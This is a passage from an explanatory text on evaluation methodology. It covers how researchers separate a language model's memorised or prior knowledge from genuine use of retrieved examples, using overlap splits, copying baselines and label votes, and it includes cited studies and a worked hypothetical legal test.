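Prior knowledge is harder to separate from retrieval in search agents, which are models that write their own web queries over many rounds. An agent may find an answer online, or it may start with a likely answer and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigated this with BrowseComp, an established test of hard-to-find facts.

Six models without any tools answered an average of 26.1% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The best, MiniMax M2.5, reached 44.5%. The models could then search a fixed collection of documents, with every document that supported the right answer removed. The average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%.

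Useless search results led to worse performance than no search, so retrieval can lower a score below its closed-book level. This may also have happened to the invented system on space law.

The researchers conclude that agents use search largely to verify information they already have. Their best evidence is that, for every model they analysed, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The drop to 6.2% is weaker evidence, because the remaining collection included documents that looked relevant but were not. These could lead to wrong answers even from an agent that relied on what it found.

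The researchers also wrote a new test of 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They left out widely reported events, and reviewers rejected a question if older sources could replace all the recent ones. Every model scored below 2% on it without search. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People with a web browser solved 31% of the new test and 30% of BrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves.

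The models' rankings also changed. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 51.4%, the lowest of the 11 models, and GLM 5.1 scored 68.0%. On the new test, DeepSeek v3.2 scored higher than GLM 5.1, at 37.6% to 33.9%.

Closed-book scores explain only part of these drops. Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest closed-book score of the six models, 19.7%, but lost 30 points between BrowseComp and the new test. MiniMax M2.5, with more than twice that closed-book score, lost 32. Models may know enough about an older subject to search in the right place even when they can't recall the answer. Search tools may also find recent, obscure pages less reliably than people do.

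A test of recent facts works only for a while, because developers train new models on later data and an agent may find the answers online once the questions are public. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 test whose designers meant its questions to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26 out of 100 on it without any documents.

### Invented worlds and invented companies

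Fictional material is another source of questions that a model cannot answer from its training alone. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote questions about the world of *The Dark Eye*, a German role-playing game. They used three of its sourcebooks as the retrieval base and had a language model grade the answers to 585 questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

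Without retrieval, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 1.34 and a much larger model from the same family averaged 1.32, both close to the minimum score. With retrieval, the smaller model averaged between 3.41 and 3.90, depending on the set-up. A researcher regraded 50 answers, and in most of the large disagreements the original grader had given a 1 and the researcher a 3 or 4. Such errors could make the averages without retrieval slightly too low, but they can't account for a difference of more than two points.

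The experiment shows that the system depends on the sourcebooks, but it does not show that the system generalises. Each of the 585 questions has its answer in a single section of a book, so the model could often answer by reproducing the passage. Hauck and colleagues also wrote 30 questions that require several passages, and had experts on the game grade the answers. Ratings rose from 1.19 without retrieval to between 2.78 and 3.01 with it. These answers are better evidence that a model can do more than copy, though there were only 30 questions.

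*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses invented companies, products and people in 114 Japanese questions, which were also translated into English. The models were given the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the scores. The categories are skills, such as combining several documents, reasoning over them or reading tables. GPT-5 scored between 83% and 87% in the four main skills in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B scored 37% on logic and 13% on reasoning. The models can't have read about these companies, so differences in prior factual knowledge are unlikely to explain such gaps.

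For 54 of the questions, the researchers removed the documents that contained the answer but left the irrelevant ones, so the right response was to decline. These questions and six others based on contradictory or incomplete documents form a separate abstention category. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95% of that category right in Japanese and Llama 3.1 8B got 60%. Many models gave plausible but unsupported answers instead of declining.

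General knowledge helps even with fictional material. The few correct closed-book answers about *The Dark Eye* concerned facts that also hold in the real world, such as mangroves anchoring themselves with stilt roots. Some questions in *LIT-RAGBench* depend on general knowledge by design. For example, deciding whether a room's ban on electronic devices covers wireless earphones requires knowing what earphones are. A model may well have more of this knowledge in some categories than in others.

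A published fictional world is not entirely new to a model either. When the larger model in the German study answered without retrieval, its wrong answers named people and places that exist elsewhere in the game's world. Its training data evidently included something about the game, though not enough for it to answer the questions.

Newly invented material can also overlap with reality. Liu and colleagues asked a model to write new questions about entirely different entities and facts, and other models could still answer between 18% and 53% of them without documents. One question asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, a real film. Another was about the guitarist of an invented band called The Echoes, but a real band has the same name and a different guitarist. Replacing names in existing questions worked better, with closed-book scores between 1% and 17%, but it keeps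 the original pattern of facts, so a renamed university still trains doctors in its medical school.

A legal evaluator could use the same approach for maritime law by inventing a port authority with its own rules on late cargo. Those rules could not have been in the model's training data, but the model would have learned how the law usually treats delay, and it would answer correctly wherever the invented rules matched. At least some of the rules should therefore differ from the usual law.

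## Splitting test questions by their overlap with known examples

An existing test usually mixes questions that resemble the system's examples with questions that don't. When evaluators can't invent new material, they can sort the test questions by how similar each one is to the closest example available to the system. Subject labels are less reliable for this, since a maritime question may closely match a stored contract case.

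### Repeated questions, repeated answers and neither

Lewis and colleagues used their scale of familiarity to divide the test questions in three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google; TriviaQA, from trivia websites; and WebQuestions, from a search engine's suggestions. The creators of each set had split it at random into training and test parts, and no question appeared word for word in both.

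A program that ignored capitalisation, punctuation and articles could find the repeated answers. For 63.6% of the Natural Questions test questions, the answer also occurred in the training set. The figure was 71.7% for TriviaQA, which lists nearly 14 accepted forms of each answer on average, and 57.9% for WebQuestions.

Identifying repeated questions required human judgement, so the researchers took 1,000 test questions from each set and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each one. A test question counted as repeated if any of these was a paraphrase with the same answer. The annotators found repeats for 32.5% of the sample from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. Two people checked 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them.

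The split gave three groups: questions that repeat a training question, new questions whose answers appear in the training set, and new questions whose answers do not. In Natural Questions, each group makes up roughly a third of the test set. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither |
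|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages before it answers. T5-11B and the smaller BART are closed-book models. The researchers fine-tuned BART on the training questions, and another team had already fine-tuned T5-11B on them. The lookup returns the answer to the most similar training question, as direct copying does in the invented legal test.

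The lookup must score zero in the last group, because it only returns answers from the training part and none of those are correct there. A correct answer in that group therefore can't be a copied training answer. On repeated questions, the lookup comes within two points of Fusion-in-Decoder, so a high score there is weak evidence of any ability beyond finding a match.

BART's scores closely follow the lookup's in every group. Given the group sizes, about 86% of BART's correct answers were to repeated questions, compared with about 46% for Fusion-in-Decoder. T5-11B scored highest of the four on repeated questions but lost most of its accuracy on new ones, which suggests that its extra size mainly helped it memorise training questions.

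Fusion-in-Decoder scores 48.3% on questions with repeated answers, far above the lookup's 7.0%, so it can connect a new question to the right answer. It scores 34.5% in the last group, so it can also give answers absent from the training part. But this split compares test questions with training examples, not with Wikipedia, so the model may still have reproduced those answers by copying them from retrieved passages.

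The last group can also be empty. In the invented legal test, all four possible answers presumably occur many times among the 500 stored examples, so no test question has a new answer. An evaluator of such a test can sort its questions only by how similar they are to the stored questions.

### Grading questions by similarity

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured overlap on a scale instead of using fixed groups. They turned each text into a list of word counts and scored each test text by its highest cosine similarity to any training text. They then divided each test set into four bands, from below 0.25 to 0.75 and above, and measured how well fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, did in each.

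BERT's F1 score for finding chemical names in patents rose from 85.6 in the second band to 93.7 in the third and 96.7 in the fourth. For gene names it rose from 74.5 to 82.4 and 87.1, but then fell to 78.5 in the band closest to the training data. That band held only 47 of the 5,000 test texts. Six of them had exact matches in the training data and caused a large drop in the share of names that BERT found, so the model had evidently not learned even these training examples well.

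When the researchers divided the gene texts into four groups of equal size, the score rose steadily from 75.4 to 85.9. Groups of equal size avoid tiny samples, but each may cover a wide range of similarity. In the most similar quarter, similarity ranged from 0.38 to 1.

Overlap mattered less for film reviews, where accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1% across the four equal groups. Word counts are also a crude measure for this task, since "good movie" and "it 's still not a good movie" received the highest possible similarity despite their opposite meanings.

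The way a data set is divided can also create overlap. In a set of sentences about protein interactions, a random division put sentences from the same document in both the training and test parts. BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, scored 77.9 with this division and 64.4 when all sentences from a document were kept in the same part. The same could happen if the solved examples in a retrieval base come from the same court judgments as the test questions.

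### Familiar questions may simply be easier

A gap between the groups shows that a system does better on familiar questions, but familiarity may not be the reason. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to occur in the training data and may also be easier to guess. Lewis and colleagues point out that such answers should be rarer in their last group, so a model that is accurate mostly on common facts would do badly there even if it had memorised no training questions.

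A model that has never seen the known examples can show how much easier the overlapping questions are for reasons other than copying. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify records of coding sessions and found that 56 of their 200 test sessions overlapped with the training records. A model without this training correctly judged whether a session involved coding for 83.9% of the overlapping sessions and 68.1% of the others, a gap of about 16 points.

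Removing the 56 sessions lowered the trained models' accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points, depending on the model and the question. It lowered the untrained model's coding accuracy by 4.4 points, from 72.5% to 68.1%. The trained models may therefore have gained nothing from the overlap, although the raw difference between the groups suggests that they did.

Other tests also show that questions that overlap with known examples tend to be easier. *FlexiSLM*, a 2026 paper on a speech model, found 60 of one test's 300 questions among the model's training prompts. Removing exact matches lowered the overall scores of most systems, which the paper attributes to the removal of common, easy questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that easier programming problems were more likely to have a close match in the published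 training data of the model Olmo 3.

Retrieval quality can differ between the groups too. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) divides new questions into those that combine familiar elements in a new way and those that mention a person, place or other entity absent from the training questions. The search program's top 20 results included a passage containing the answer for 89.5% of repeated questions, but for only about 75% of each kind of new question. Part of the accuracy gap therefore comes from the search rather than from the model that reads the results.

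Unfamiliar names were not the main obstacle for the model itself. When the researchers replaced them with familiar ones in 100 questions and the supporting passages, Fusion-in-Decoder gave the same answer in 73 cases. Among questions that combined familiar elements, those about common subjects were harder. Common subjects have more passages that appear to answer the question but don't. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the United States, the model gave the number of farms, which it had found in a passage from the same article.

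### The same questions before and after training

The objection is much weaker if the comparison uses the same questions throughout. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of BART on the same collection of question-answering data. They also trained the second version on two artificial data sets designed to teach simple numerical reasoning. If the second version did better on questions unlike anything in the training data, the improvement could not have come from recalling answers in the added examples.

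To find such questions, the researchers scored the similarity of each test item to each training item as

*s* = 100 × [cos(**q**, **q′**) + cos(**a**, **a′**)] / 2,

where **q** and **a** are the embeddings of the test question (with its accompanying passage) and answer, and **q′** and **a′** are those of the training item. They kept test items whose highest score was below 60, a limit they chose by inspecting the closest pairs. They then removed any item whose answer shared a word with the answer of its closest match.

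This left 652 questions from DROP, a test of numerical reasoning over a passage, and 197 from ROPES, which asks about situations described in a passage. The extra training raised the average score over three runs from 41.7 to 45.5 on DROP (a relative gain of 9.0%) and from 41.9 to 52.6 on ROPES (25.7%). Scores on four other tests, which the added data were not meant to help, did not change significantly.

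The method does not require access to the original pretraining data, because both versions started from the same pretrained model and so shared whatever BART had already learned about a question. But the result measures only the effect of the added data, not how much of the remaining score came from memory. The researchers also left out DROP questions with numerical answers, which is a notable gap because DROP tests numerical reasoning. They did so because small numbers occur so often in the training data that the filter would have removed most of these questions.

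An evaluator of a retrieval system can make a similar comparison without training anything, by calculating the retrieval gain separately for each level of overlap. Suppose a lawyer sorts the 240 questions of the invented legal test by their closest stored example:

| Closest stored example | Questions | Correct, closed-book | Correct, with retrieval | Retrieval gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point of law, nearly the same facts | 90 | 58 (64%) | 84 (93%) | 29 points |
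| Same point of law, different facts | 90 | 49 (54%) | 65 (72%) | 18 points |
| Nothing on the point | 60 | 27 (45%) | 29 (48%) | 3 points |

With retrieval, the first group scores 45 points higher than the last. But it already scored 19 points higher in the closed-book run, perhaps because its questions are easier or more familiar from training. Retrieval therefore raised the first group's score by 26 points more than the last group's. These invented figures would be good evidence that the system depends on having a similar example, but they would not show whether it repeated the stored answer or used the example to work out its own.

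### Choosing the repeated questions at random

If a researcher decides at random which test questions enter the training data, those questions should be no easier than the others on average. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models this way. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with test questions inserted. They randomly assigned each question to appear between 0 and 256 times.

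In models trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), a single appearance of a question in the training data raised accuracy on three of the tests. Accuracy on questions that never appeared was mostly no better than in the ordinary models, and on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, it fell. Another model, trained on reworded MMLU questions, could not answer the originals. The models had apparently memorised the inserted questions without learning how to do the task.

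Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used these models to study how to correct a score for memorised questions. Dropping the memorised questions works if they are a random sample of the test. If they are mostly hard, the remaining questions are easier than the full test, so the corrected score is still too high.

One alternative replaces the result for each question with

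*pc* + (1 − *p*)*y*,

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *p* is the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, and *c* is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without seeing it. A correct answer with *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4 then counts as 0.52 instead of 1. The correction depends on good estimates of both probabilities. Methods for estimating *p* did little better than chance for questions inserted once, though they were almost perfect for those inserted 64 times or more.

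### Overlap in recent models

Recent evaluations often remove overlapping questions instead of scoring them separately. *Concise-9B* (2026), which describes a reasoning model trained to give shorter answers, excluded 427 questions from MMLU-Pro, many of them adapted from older MMLU questions. *Dr. Free* (2026) compared 51,713 test questions with the training data generated for a search agent. Only 25 had both similar wording and the same answer, and four of those asked for the same fact. By the same measure, the training set of an earlier agent, Search-R1, had 1,108 matches. These checks cover the data used to train the systems after pretraining, but not the pretraining data itself.

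Matching by wording can also miss most of the overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They used embeddings to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

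Their training experiments raise a further problem for overlap splits. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half, which had no rewritten versions in the training data, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories did not improve, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

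These gains count as generalisation by the definition used here, because the model had no close variant of the questions it answered. But they may not extend beyond questions written to the same pattern. Training on other questions from the same test can therefore inflate a model's score even on the group of questions without close matches.

This seems to conflict with the results from the Hubble models, which learned little about the rest of a test from the questions inserted into their training data. The results may differ because the Hubble models were trained on questions and answers during pretraining, whereas Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on worked solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

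### When the training data are closed

An evaluator with access to the retrieval base can sort questions by their overlap with it even if the model's training data are secret. But some questions without a match in the base may have one in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at 30 models and found information about overlap between training and test data for only nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these and published their own overlap figures for the other five.

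An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can still make the before-and-after comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, whose pretraining data they could not inspect. They fine-tuned one copy on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten MuSR mysteries, four rewrites for each of 125 questions. The second copy scored 9.9 points higher on the other 125 questions. Any earlier exposure to MuSR would have affected both copies.

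Evaluators who can only query a model have several substitutes for searching its training data. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for each multiple-choice question and flags it if it finds a nearly identical version. A question that is online may not have been in the training data, or the model may not have remembered it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) therefore tests for memorisation by rewording questions without changing the knowledge they require. A fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the familiar wording, although the new wording could also be harder to understand.

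Another approach is to measure how much of a question the model can recite. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models received the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles and had to supply the rest. For each standard deviation increase in how accurately a model did this, its odds of solving the riddle rose by 43%, but its odds of solving an altered version, for which the well-known answer was wrong, fell by 24%. This fall suggests that models did not do better on the riddles they remembered merely because those riddles were easier.

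## Comparing the model with direct copying of the retrieved labels

Sorting questions by overlap can show that a system depends on similar examples, but not how well it would do by repeating their labels. A direct copying baseline measures this by returning one of the retrieved examples' labels without using a language model. If the baseline scores nearly as high as the model, the labels in the prompt were enough to produce most of the correct answers, whether or not the model copied them.

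### Voting with the retrieved examples

The simplest baseline returns the label of the nearest example, as in the invented legal test and in the lookup that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020. A *k*-nearest-neighbour vote returns the most common label among the *k* nearest examples. Distance weighting gives closer examples more influence, for instance by counting each vote as 1/*d*, where *d* is the example's distance from the question.

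Suppose a search program retrieves five cases. Two lie at distance 1 from the question and have the label "the claim succeeds". Three lie at distance 2 and have the label "the claim fails". A plain vote returns "fails" by three to two. A vote weighted by the inverse of distance returns "succeeds", because the two closer cases count for 2 × 1/1 = 2 and the other three for 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

Label consensus is the share of retrieved examples that have the most common label, here three out of five, or 60%. It does not account for distance, so a distance-weighted vote can produce a different label.

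The comparison is informative only if the vote and the model use the same examples. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which weighs the accuracy of language models against their cost, the vote uses all the labelled training texts, while the language model is given at most five. This setup is reasonable for choosing the cheaper system, but a difference in accuracy could come from either the examples or the method.

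*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) compares language models with copying the label of the nearest stored example. The task was to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types, with ten stored examples of each. Copying gave 85.4% accuracy. With 20 retrieved examples, OPT 13B reached 85.7% and Llama 2 70B reached 90.6%. OPT 13B barely improved on copying, but copying used one example where the models had 20, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate a vote among all 20 would have been.

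### The share of the gain that copying recovers

With a closed-book run as well, an evaluator can calculate how much of the retrieval gain copying would achieve:

recovered share = (copying − closed-book) / (with retrieval − closed-book).

The share is 0% if copying does no better than the closed-book run and 100% if it does as well as the model with retrieval. For the invented legal test, the shares are:

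| Field | Gain from retrieval | Copying minus closed-book | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 68 − 48 = 20 | 64 − 48 = 16 | 80% |
| Employment | 48 − 36 = 12 | 45 − 36 = 9 | 75% |
| Tax | 33 − 25 = 8 | 28 − 25 = 3 | 38% |
| Family | 18 − 15 = 3 | 12 − 15 = −3 | −100% |
| Maritime | 9 − 6 = 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | −100% |
| Space | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 100% |
| **Total** | **178 − 134 = 44** | **154 − 134 = 20** | **45%** |

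Copying the nearest retrieved label would produce four fifths of the gain in contract law. It would produce a much smaller share in tax law, so the model probably used something besides the nearest label there.

The share of −100% for family law is meaningless because retrieval added only three correct answers there. The share would have been −75% if retrieval had added four and −150% if it had added two. Space law has a share of 100% even though retrieval lowered the score. The share is useful only when the gain from retrieval is positive and large enough that a few questions would not change the share much.

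The overall 45% is also hard to interpret. In contract, employment and tax law combined, copying recovers 28 of the 40 additional correct answers (70%). The total is lower because copying does worse than the closed-book run in the other three fields, where the nearest label is often wrong and copying has no prior knowledge to use instead.

The formula compares totals, and the model and the baseline may have answered different questions correctly. A share of 80% therefore does not mean that the model copied 80% of its additional answers.

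### An audit of political text labelling

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, applied this control to models that label political texts. Human coders had already sorted the texts using codebooks, which define each category. The three data sets contain sentences from party platforms (49 policy categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 categories) and US news reports of protests (five categories).

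For each text, a search program retrieved the labelled training texts with the highest cosine similarity, taking 8 for party platforms, 20 for political violence and 10 for protests. The researchers chose these numbers on separate development data and removed training texts that also appeared in the evaluation data. The vote returned the most common label among the examples in the model's prompt and broke ties by total similarity. In the run without retrieval, the model received the codebook but no examples.

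The table shows scores on the test data. They are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over categories in proportion to their size.

| Texts | Model | Codebook only | Codebook and examples | Vote | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | Mistral 7B | 40.4 | 55.1 | 51.5 | 75% |
| Party platforms | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 | 35% |
| Political violence | Mistral 7B | 54.8 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 93% |
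| Political violence | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 55% |
| Protests | Mistral 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 64.9 | – |
| Protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.2 | 63.9 | 64.9 | – |

Mishra and colleagues report that the vote recovered 74% to 93% of the gain on party platforms and political violence, across both development and test data. They left out the protest reports because the gain there was small and depended on the prompt. Their range covers only Mistral 7B, a small, old model. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, gives 35% to 55%.

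Llama's share is lower partly because it scored higher than Mistral without retrieval, so the lower share does not by itself show that the larger model copies less. If Llama had started from Mistral's closed-book score of 40.4 on party platforms and still reached 57.0 with examples, its share would have been 67% instead of 35%. Most of the difference in share between the two models on these texts therefore comes from their closed-book scores.

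The wording of the closed-book prompt also affects the recovered share. When the prompts listed only the category names instead of the full codebook, Llama's score on political violence without examples fell from 70.4 to 59.1. Its score with examples hardly changed, at 80.8, but the recovered share rose from 55% to 78%. Evaluators should therefore publish all three scores along with the share.

The researchers conclude that the labels of nearby examples explain most of the gain on the two tasks. For Mistral, the comparison shows that those labels were enough to produce most of the gain, but not that the model used them. The researchers' separate experiments with altered labels test more directly whether it did.

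### When the retrieved labels disagree

A vote among the retrieved labels works best when they agree. Average label consensus was 52.5% for party platforms, 70.0% for protests and 75.9% for political violence. The vote came closest to Mistral's performance on political violence.

Mishra and colleagues also compared accuracy on different groups of development texts. When all eight examples for a party-platform sentence had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, Llama 89.2% and Mistral 83.1%. The models sometimes gave a different label when the unanimous one was correct. In the quarter of sentences where the two leading labels had the most similar support, the vote was right 28.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for Llama and 47.6% for Mistral.

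This pattern may mean that the models are good at resolving conflicts between examples. But in a close vote the examples barely favour one label over another, so a model could also beat the vote by ignoring them and relying on what it learned in training. A closed-book run on the same sentences, without the retrieved examples, would help to separate these explanations.

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, looked at the effect of consensus in 19 sets of tabular data, in which each row describes a case such as a patient, a loan applicant or a website, and the task is to predict its label. They measured the distance between two rows **x** and **z** as

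*d*(**x**, **z**) = √[Σ(*xⱼ* − *zⱼ*)² + *m*],

where the sum runs over the numerical columns, rescaled to a common range of variation, and *m* is the number of other columns in which the rows differ. For every test row, four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and a distance-weighted vote received the same eight nearest rows.

The vote was right on 85.50% of rows, averaged over the data sets, and the best model, Gemma 3 27B, on 85.26%. Chance could easily produce that difference. The other three models scored 1.9 to 3.5 points below the vote. The vote also had the highest average accuracy at every number of stored rows tested, from 16 to the full training set.

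The results depended on consensus:

- When only four of the eight neighbours shared the most common label, three of the four models beat the vote. Gemma 3 27B did so by 3.6 points.
- When five, six or seven agreed, every model did worse than the vote on average. Qwen3-8B was 9.9 points behind when five agreed.
- When all eight agreed, the differences were close to zero.

The distance to the neighbours also mattered, at least when no more than half of them agreed. In the 20% of rows with the closest neighbours, Gemma 3 27B scored 8.1 points higher than the vote. In the 20% with the most distant neighbours, all four models scored lower than the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points.

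A model that generalises should outperform copying by the most where the examples are least like the question, so these losses are evidence that these models do not generalise on this kind of data. The evidence is limited because the models had to answer with a single label, without reasoning in writing first, and saw the order of the neighbours but not the distances, which the vote used. The "distant" neighbours were also distant only compared with other rows in the same data set, so some may still have been fairly similar to the question.

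### Matching the vote without copying

A model and a vote among the retrieved labels can have the same accuracy and still give different answers. On a set of credit applications, Gemma 3 12B and the vote both scored 73.6%. The model was right and the vote wrong on 4.8% of the rows, and the reverse was true on another 4.8%. Because there were only two possible labels, these rows were all the disagreements, nearly one row in ten.

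Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, found a more extreme case. They compared three language models with votes among the same retrieved texts, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*),

where *p* is the share of cases on which two predictors agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a task that asks whether a person or a machine wrote a text, GPT-4o-mini and the vote both scored 58% with 20 examples, but kappa was −0.02. The model was no more likely to agree with the vote than two unrelated predictors would be.

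On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, GPT-4o-mini scored 89% and the vote scored 88% with 20 examples, and the kappa between them was 0.86. Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that models behave much like a vote when the retrieved examples are relevant, and that a vote could then safely replace the model. The results support replacing the model on tasks like this one, but they are weaker evidence about how it reaches its answers, because two accurate predictors will often agree whatever methods they use.

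Suppose a model answers 85% of contract questions correctly without using the retrieved labels, the copying baseline answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the questions. Both are wrong on another 3%, and with three wrong options, their answers match on about a third of those. They therefore agree on about 69% of the questions, even though the model has copied nothing.

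For AG News with ten examples, the same calculation predicts agreement on about 79% of articles. The actual figure was about 90%. Copying could explain the difference, but so could ambiguous articles. For example, a report on a technology company's profits could fit either business or technology, and both predictors may give it the same wrong label.

Shared errors are more informative than agreement on correct answers. In the invented legal test, the model with retrieval misses 12 of the 80 contract questions and the copying baseline misses 16. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same wrong answer to about one question. If they gave the same wrong answer to nine, copying would be a likely explanation, although the evaluator would still have to check whether those questions were unusually confusing.

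### Beating the vote without generalising

Prior knowledge can put a model ahead of the vote. Narnoli and Surdeanu also tested whether models could tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% whether it was given 1, 10, 20 or 30 examples, while the vote scored between 68% and 73%. The model's lead probably has little to do with the examples, since adding more of them made no difference. The model had presumably learned to judge sentiment in training, and may have seen some of these well-known sentences then.

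The vote may also be a poor way to use the examples. On tweets with four possible labels, a vote among 30 retrieved examples scored 47% and GPT-4o-mini scored 74%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, scored 63% when trained on the words and labels of the same 30 examples. That is 16 points above the vote, out of the model's 27-point lead, without any language model, so comparing the model only with the vote would exaggerate what the model adds.

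A model can also disagree with the vote because it copies by a different rule. One of Mishra and colleagues' party-platform sentences reads "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." Its eight retrieved examples had six different labels. The labels for equality and civic-mindedness appeared twice each, and the rule for ties would select equality. Mistral instead gave the nearest example's label, economic growth. The correct label, market regulation, appeared once, in fourth place.

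The model and the vote were both wrong, but the model gave the same answer as copying the nearest label would. If that label had been right, the model would have beaten the vote by copying. An evaluator should therefore compare the model with several copying rules, including the nearest label, a plain vote and a weighted vote.

A stronger baseline would combine copying with the model's prior knowledge. In the invented legal test, an evaluator could use the copied label in contract, employment and tax law and the model's closed-book answer in the other three fields. This rule gets 162 questions right and recovers 28 of the 44 additional answers, or 64%, compared with 45% for copying alone. Choosing the fields after seeing the results overstates the rule's accuracy, so the evaluator should choose them using separate questions. The evaluator could also use the copied label wherever most of the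 retrieved examples agree and the closed-book answer elsewhere.

A model that beats all of these baselines may still have adapted a near-identical example, which counts as reproduction. The evaluator can get better evidence of generalisation by repeating the comparison on questions that have no close match in the retrieval base or, as far as anyone can tell, in the training data.

### Model size and newer models

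Researchers can also design a test so that copying and applying a rule give different answers. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with invented word endings. A prompt might explain that "-or" means big, "-il" small, "-um" one and "-nak" many, then give made-up words for "small one", "small many" and "big one". The model has to form the word for "big many" from the new stem "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the "big one" example gives "wug-or-um".

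The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 open models assigned to the copied answer and to the answer that followed the definitions. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Model size did not explain these differences. Pythia-12B gave more probability to the copied answer, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, gave more to the other. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did slightly worse than Gemma 3 12B.

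None of the models in these comparisons is a current frontier model, so the recovered shares may not hold for the strongest systems. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent model, but it tests forecasting rather than labelling. The models received the settings of an AI training run and the first fifth of its results, and had to predict the rest. A score of 0 means doing no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

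On loss curves, which track a model's error during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.670 without examples and 0.799 with three related runs in its prompt. A simple rule that carried over the results of the same three runs scored 0.597, below the model's score without examples, so copying this way cannot explain the gain. But training runs differ in scale and length, which makes a curve harder to copy than a label. A better copying rule might have scored higher, and the result does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol would compare with a vote among retrieved labels on a labelling task.

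## Changing the retrieved examples and asking the same questions again

A vote among the retrieved labels shows how many answers a model could have copied, but not whether it copied them. An evaluator who controls the retrieval base can test this more directly by changing the base and asking the same questions again. If the answers differ more than they do between two identical runs, the change to the base caused the difference.

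This is stronger evidence than a comparison between categories, because the difficulty of the questions and the model's prior knowledge stay the same.

### The difference in gains

An evaluator who can't alter the base can still compare the retrieval gain in the categories it covers with the gain in those it doesn't:

difference in gains = gain in covered categories − gain in uncovered categories.

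In the invented legal test, retrieval raises the total number of correct answers in contract, employment, tax and family law from 124 to 167 out of 220, a gain of 19.5 percentage points. In maritime and space law, the total rises from 10 to 11 out of 20, a gain of 5 points. The difference between the gains is 14.5 points.

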